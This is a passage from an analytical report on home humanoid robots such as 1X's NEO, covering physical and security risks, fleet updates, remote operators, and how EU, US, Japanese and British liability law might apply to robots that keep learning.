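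NEO's hands can go under water, but its body is only splash-proof, so a burst pipe or an overflowing bath could damage it. Wet floors also make a two-legged robot more likely to slip. Remote operators may also struggle with liquids, because consumer headsets give them no sense of touch. Road to VR compares the job to pouring wine with numb hands.

In July 2026, 1X showed new hands that can sense touch and control their grip. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the hands still needed reliable autonomy before NEO could handle everyday chores. A hand that detects a glass slipping is safer only if the software responds correctly.

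Some manufacturers are waiting longer to put humanoids in homes. Brian Gu, co-president of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, said in November that his company might consider homes one or two years after a successful launch in its own showrooms. Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026) reports that he named safety around children, older people and pets as one of the challenges. Older versions of Agility's warehouse humanoid, Digit, needed protective barriers, according to the Russian business site Инк. Barriers are practical in a warehouse, but they would prevent a home robot from handing people their coats.

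### Hacking

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a serious flaw in several of Unitree's humanoid and four-legged robots. The robots all used the same built-in key to protect their Bluetooth set-up. Anyone within range who knew the key could hide a command in the Wi-Fi details and take full control. An infected robot could infect others nearby.

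UniPwn is a finding because the attack was published and other people could check it. It applied to Unitree's robots, not NEO, but NEO also has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, as well as 5G, and 1X designed NEO so that owners can control it from anywhere in the world. A thief who stole an owner's login, or an abusive former partner who still had the password, might be able to use the robot to look for valuables and open the front door. 1X could reduce this risk by requiring someone in the house to approve each remote session, but then owners couldn't use NEO to check on an empty home.

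### The gap between two safety standards

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal-care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement, and machines that carry people. Manufacturers must identify hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong decisions by the software. They must try to remove each hazard through design, then add protection against what remains, and finally warn users about anything left over. Safety functions such as emergency stops must also meet set reliability levels.

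The standard fit the home robots of 2014 reasonably well, since almost none had two legs. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. 1X lists NEO's top running speed as 6.2 metres per second, just over 22 km/h, so the company might have to cap the speed in software for the standard to cover NEO. ISO is revising the text to cover service robots more broadly.

ISO is still developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance, and the committee has to decide what counts as a safe stop for them. The existing standard for home robots predates humanoid housekeepers, so neither standard fully covers them. 1X could apply the relevant parts of both. Its published specifications for NEO include the head-injury figure but no safety standard.

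The division may not fit NEO for long. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, 1X has agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs by 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT.

### One update, ten thousand robots

1X plans to improve NEO through updates, and a bad one could reach the whole fleet. For example, if a hypothetical update caused one extra fall per 1,000 hours of work, 10,000 robots each working four hours a day would have about 40 extra falls a day, or 280 a week. 1X wants to be able to build 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and a fleet of that size could have ten times as many falls from the same update.

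1X could limit the damage by sending each update to a few homes first. In a week, a hundred robots would work 2,800 hours and fall about three times, with a 94% chance of at least one fall. The company could then withdraw the update before it reached the other 9,900 robots.

This works less well for rare faults. If the update caused a fall once in 100,000 hours, the first hundred robots would go 250 days on average before a fall, while the full fleet would have one every two and a half days. A seasonal fault, such as tripping over Christmas lights, could go unnoticed in an October trial and then appear across the fleet in December. An attacker who gained control of 1X's update system would skip the trial.

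Larger fleets also need more operators. If 10,000 owners each used an hour of Expert Mode a day, 1X would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts daily. If operators cost $30 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription would pay for only about 33 minutes of help a day, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot. 1X therefore has to increase NEO's autonomy, ration the sessions or find cheaper operators. Some delivery-robot companies already employ people in low-wage countries to oversee several machines each, the Hindustan Times reports. But an operator watching four homes at once is less likely to notice a toddler in one of them.

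### Does remote help make early deployment safer?

Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) argues that remote operators are the most honest route to real home robots. Homes vary too much for a simulator to cover, so a robot has to learn in them, and a person should do the difficult work until it has learned. 1X also tells buyers about its operators, whereas Elon Musk did not mention on stage that people were partly controlling the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in 2024.

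This argument is good as far as judgement goes. A person is much better than today's software at noticing that a bottle contains bleach or that a child has crawled under the table. For an unfamiliar chore, a trained operator who can see the room is probably safer than a model doing it for the first time. But operators can't prevent a sudden fall or feel what the robot's hands are holding, and they create a privacy risk that a fully autonomous robot might avoid.

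Remote help can also make the robot look more capable than it is. Gizmodo contrasts the launch video, which had nearly 30 million views by X's count, with Stern's discovery that a person was doing all the work. After a month of clean dishes, an owner might reasonably trust NEO to load the dishwasher while a baby plays nearby, without realising that the software had never done it unaided.

1X could fix much of this by publishing how many hours NEO works without help, how often an operator has to step in for each chore, and how often it falls. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a human driver had to take over. Those reports were easy to misread, since a company could improve its numbers by choosing quieter streets, but they gave outsiders figures they could question. The app could also show each owner which chores the software has completed alone in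 their home.

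## Who answers for a robot that keeps learning: European Union law

Three European Union laws affect who is responsible when a learning robot hurts someone. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it. The AI Act places duties on companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. The Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people injured by a defective product. As of early December 2026, most of the rules that matter for robots are about to take effect.

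| Law | Number | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 2024/2853 | To products first sold or used commercially in the EU after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 2023/1230 | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI in products | 2024/1689 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI rules for machinery | To be added to 2023/1230 | By 2 August 2028 |

The two regulations apply directly in every member state, but a directive works through national laws, and many of these are late. In June 2026, only Hungary had passed its law, while ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Someone injured in a country that hasn't passed its law on time generally can't sue a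 company under the directive itself, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The 1985 liability rules will also apply for years alongside the new ones, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out. Suppose a family receives a home robot in November 2026, their neighbours get the same model in January 2027, and one faulty update makes both robots drop things. The maker can defend itself against a claim about the family's robot, but not the neighbours', by showing that the fault probably didn't exist when it sold the robot. Jones Day adds that a substantial update may bring an older product under the new rules.

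### Limits on machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase it doesn't define. If a maker designs such a machine to work with some autonomy, Annex III sets three conditions for its control system:

- It must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
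- It must record data on the decisions of any safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Other parts of the annex apply to all machines but matter a great deal for robots that learn. Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Nothing the machine holds may fall, and a lost connection must not lead to danger. The connection requirement is hard to meet for a robot whose model runs in a distant data centre.

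A maker can define a home robot's movement space with a map of the rooms, but defining its task is much harder. A limit of "household chores" excludes almost nothing. If the maker lists thirty chores instead, the robot can't lawfully try a thirty-first until the maker extends the list, which removes much of the point of a general-purpose robot. The recitals (explanatory notes) of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* suggest that legislators mainly had simpler machines in mind. They describe recent machines as doing "defined tasks" in "structured environments" while learning new actions in that context, and treat work in unstructured places as a further refinement.

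Harmonised standards, which give makers a recognised way to comply, could eventually clarify what a defined task means for a household humanoid. Until they exist, makers must assess the risks themselves using current technical standards, as Taylor Wessing (2026) advises. If the state of the art makes one of the annex's aims unattainable, the maker must get as close to it as possible. That allowance may matter for two-legged robots, since the annex requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over.

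### When an outside body has to check the robot

Makers can assess most machines themselves. But when a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. The maker can have this body examine a sample robot, check each robot, or approve and monitor the company's quality system.

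For example, a learned system that spots people and slows the robot's arm performs a safety function, but a policy for folding towels doesn't. A policy for carrying hot pans probably doesn't either, because its purpose is to move the pan, not to protect anyone. So the maker could do its own assessment of that policy, even though an error could burn someone badly.

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a notified body can examine a simple, separate safety system much more thoroughly than a large neural network. Such a system can limit the robot's speed and force whatever the learned policy does. These limits protect people from blows and trapped fingers, but they protect less well against boiling water, because a robot can spill it while moving slowly and gently.

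It is also unclear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn by itself, but it does much more than carry out a fixed routine. If regulators exempt frozen networks, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by retraining the network in-house and releasing a new version every week.

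The regulation might not cover home robots. Article 2 excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment, and the recitals give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. It is unclear whether a humanoid robot that does laundry counts as a household appliance. If it does, general product safety law would still apply, but the limits on self-evolving behaviour would not, so the same robot would face stricter machine rules in a hotel than in a home.

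### What the AI Act still requires

The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A family that uses a robot to clean its kitchen is therefore not a deployer, though a company that uses robots to clean offices could be.

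The Act puts most duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, stop using the system if it seems dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, on top of the machinery rules. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to such AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the Omnibus's official number, 2026/1744, and its publication date, 24 July. The Omnibus took effect three days later.

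The European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. One rule that should carry over requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. For instance, a fleet of robots that trained mostly on its own successes in empty kitchens might do badly in crowded ones.

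Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, is not on the Commission's list, so makers' duties will carry over but deployers' duties may not. This matters less in factories, where employers already have duties under workplace safety law. A company that steers robots in other people's homes has no obvious equivalent duty to the people who live there.

If regulators treat a home robot as a household appliance with Wi-Fi, the AI Act could apply to it directly, including the duties of deployers, because radio equipment is still on the Act's original list. But the 2024 Act classifies AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, and makers of radio equipment can usually assess basic safety themselves.

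### Strict liability for software that learns

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not at fault. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

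Software now counts as a product, whether it is stored in the robot or runs over the internet. Article 7 also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Recitals are not binding, but they guide judges, and this one makes it hard for a manufacturer to defend itself by arguing that the robot learned the behaviour on its own.

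Robot manufacturers also mostly can't use the old defence that a fault appeared after the sale any more. Article 11 rules it out when the fault comes from software, an update, a connected service or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control whenever it can send updates, even if it doesn't send any, so this rule covers nearly every robot that learns from a fleet.

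A manufacturer could try to end its control by permanently giving up the ability to update its robots. If a robot then kept learning on its own and became dangerous, the manufacturer would argue that the defect arose after the sale. The injured person could reply that the robot was sold with the ability to learn something dangerous. The injured person's argument seems stronger, given Article 7, but a court might want evidence that a safer design was possible.

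Bankruptcy is a more ordinary problem, especially with start-ups. The directive lets member states compensate victims from a special fund if nobody liable can pay, but it does not require them to have one.

### When learning makes a new product

EU law treats a "substantial modification" of a product much like the creation of a new one. The two laws define the term differently, so whether a robot's learning counts as a substantial modification may depend on which law applies.

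Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. If the relevant safety law has a test for substantial changes, the Product Liability Directive uses that test. Otherwise, a change is substantial under the directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes the risk.

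Whether a new skill counts as a substantial modification therefore depends largely on what the maker planned for. Learning to carry hot pans probably doesn't count if the maker's original assessment covers it, but it might if the assessment covers only cold dishes. This encourages makers to plan ahead, but also to list every skill they can imagine and assess each one only superficially.

Under the directive's recitals, "continuous learning" can amount to a substantial modification, and the product counts as newly supplied when the modification actually happens. A court can compare one version of a centrally trained model with the next, but when weights change on the robot, there may be no clear date for the change. The rule could therefore be difficult to apply to a robot that changed slightly every day for a year.

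Learning through memory is the hardest kind to classify. Suppose an owner tells the robot to carry pans faster, and it stores the instruction as a written note. The maker could argue that the note is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. But a robot that follows such a note near a child may be defective because of how the maker designed it to handle instructions.

The original maker of a robot can't escape liability because of a substantial modification that was within its control. The main effect of such a modification is that it can restart the period for bringing claims, which normally ends ten years after a product's first sale. If someone else makes the modification without the maker's consent and then supplies the robot commercially, that person becomes liable as its manufacturer, but an owner who alters a robot for use at home does not.

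### A pan of boiling water

This case is invented. In March 2027 a family in Germany buys a home robot from a Californian maker, through a German importer. Another company supplies the model that controls it. Over the summer, robots in other homes practise carrying hot pans, and the model supplier retrains the model on their recordings. In October the maker sends the new version to the whole fleet. One evening in November, the owner asks the robot to drain the pasta. A remote operator employed by a contractor has connected to help it find the colander. The robot turns with the pan and scalds a guest.

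The AI requirements for machinery may not yet apply, since the Commission has until August 2028. If the robot counts as machinery, the authorities could ask whether the maker's risk assessment covered hot pans and whether the robot stayed within its defined task. They could fine the maker or order a recall, but neither would compensate the guest.

For that, the guest can use Germany's version of the Product Liability Directive. The burn is easy to prove, but the defect is harder because people don't expect perfect safety from a robot any more than from a cook. Suppose 10,000 robots each carry two hot pans a day and spill one in a million. A spill would happen about every 50 days, and the directive sets no threshold for a judge to use in deciding whether the robots were defective.

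Article 10 reduces this difficulty for the guest in several ways. The court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the spill, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. The first presumption would probably apply if the robot poured water on a guest who was sitting still, but probably not if the guest had stood up suddenly and knocked the pan. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the guest needs to show only that a defect was likely. In a claim about an AI system, the guest doesn't have to explain how the system works.

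The maker would have to disclose relevant evidence once the guest had made a plausible case. That could include the robot's recordings, the test results for the October version and reports of spills in other homes. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the maker withholds the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence clearly, so raw data on joint angles might not be enough.

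The maker could try to rebut the presumptions by showing, for example, that the guest caused the spill. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available, though some countries may restrict this defence. If three other robots had spilled water the week before, this defence would almost certainly fail. Neither blaming the operator nor a clause in the customer contract would reduce what the maker owes the guest. Because the maker is outside the EU, the guest could also claim from the importer.

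**The model supplier** counts as the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if its model was defective and made the robot defective. It could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design, such as a gripper that slips when wet, or in the maker's instructions. If both companies are liable, the guest can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves.

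If the owner had instead rented a different model over the internet, the guest might have a claim only against the model supplier. The robot's maker doesn't consent to such a connection merely by making it possible.

**The operator's employer** is in the least certain position. The directive covers a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, but not services in general. The software link to the operator could be such a digital service, but the operator's judgement looks more like ordinary human work. If so, the guest would need to rely on German negligence law and show that the operator did something wrong, such as watching the pan tilt and failing to stop the robot.

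The directive's disclosure rule binds defendants, so if only the contractor held the log of who was in control, a guest who sued only the maker might have to rely on national rules to get it. The Machinery Regulation also requires that an operator can check for people in the danger zone, or that the machine prevents a dangerous start or gives a warning. 1X promises to blur people in the video for privacy, but the blurring would have to leave them easy to see.

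**The owner** is neither a manufacturer nor a deployer, and would normally be liable under national law only for carelessness. Asking a robot to do a chore that its maker advertises is hardly careless, though ignoring a warning to keep guests out of the kitchen might be. Some countries are stricter. In France, a person who has custody of a thing can be liable for the harm it causes without being at fault.

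The guest also has reason to act quickly. The directive allows three years to start a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires records of the robot's safety decisions to be kept for only one. Under the regulation, those records are kept "exclusively" to show the authorities that the machine complies, so a maker might argue that an injured person can't have them. A court may well reject that argument, since the directive covers any relevant evidence the maker holds, but the point is untested.

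### The responsibility gap

The guest may get the money and still feel that nobody has answered for the burn. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they understand it well enough to predict its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns acts on rules it acquired from experience, which its makers didn't write and its operators may be unable to inspect, so neither group has enough control to deserve the blame. In his view, society has to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

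In 2017 the European Parliament warned that ordinary liability rules were inadequate for robots that learn from their own experience (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). It asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one. The Commission later proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025, so claims based on carelessness still depend on national law.

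The main reply to Matthias is that responsibility doesn't require predicting the particular accident. Someone who keeps a tiger in the garden can't know whom it will bite, but chose to keep it and knew that tigers bite. Similarly, a company that sends robots into kitchens with hot pans knows that some pans will spill. The philosopher Sven Nyholm made the related argument in 2018 that people supervise autonomous machines much as they might supervise subordinates. He pointed out that carmakers updated their automated cars after accidents, which suggests that the cars remained under human direction.

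This reply is strong for robots that learn from a fleet. In the scalding case, people chose the training data, tested the new version, decided it was ready and could have withdrawn it. The reply is weaker for a robot that changed its own weights in one kitchen, where nobody reviewed the result, although someone still decided to sell a robot that could change without a review.

Another difficulty is that the harm may result from many people's small, reasonable actions. The engineer who approved the update had seen good test results, and the operator was looking for a colander. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a robot's harm but can't find anyone who deserves it. Strict liability doesn't fill that gap, because it makes a company pay without finding that anyone did wrong. This may be acceptable, since people already live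 with accidents that are nobody's fault, and an injured guest with medical bills probably needs compensation more than a culprit. It would be less acceptable if companies treated compensation as a routine cost and stopped looking for the people who had ignored a warning.

### The United States, Japan and Britain

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Sellers are strictly liable for defective products, but in many states, a person who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The scalded guest might need an expert to describe a better way to train the robot. But American courts give claimants much broader access to a company's documents before trial than most European courts do.

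A robot is clearly a product under US product liability law, but courts have disagreed about whether software supplied separately is one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, which suggests that companies that make AI models for robots could face such claims too.

Japan's Product Liability Act, as passed in 1994, covers movable goods. A robot and its built-in software would qualify, but a model supplied over the internet would not. The Act concerns defects in the product that the maker delivered, so it is poorly suited to a fault introduced by an update six months later.

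Britain may follow the EU. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed strict liability for software and AI, and the consultation is open until 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A final report is due in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

### Are there rules for AGI or self-replicating machines?

None of the three EU laws has special rules for AGI or self-replicating machines. The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks but don't have to match human thinking. It places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful ones. Its recitals mention the risk of models copying themselves, but this refers only to software.

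The ordinary rules would still apply in many cases. Only a person or an organisation can be a manufacturer, so a company that used an AGI to design a robot would be liable for it. A company whose factory copied itself would be the manufacturer of every copy. Each copy it put to work in the EU would have to meet the machinery requirements, even if the company never sold one. The Columbia robot that assembles its own copy would probably be exempt, because EU rules exclude machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories.

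The European Union also counts a "digital manufacturing file" as a product. This is a digital template that lets automated machinery produce a physical object, and the instructions in von Neumann's self-replicating machine fit that description fairly well. A company that sold faulty instructions could therefore be liable for injuries caused by the machines built from them. But the directive only provides compensation for harm that has already happened, and a replicator that spread out of control could do far more damage than any company could pay for.
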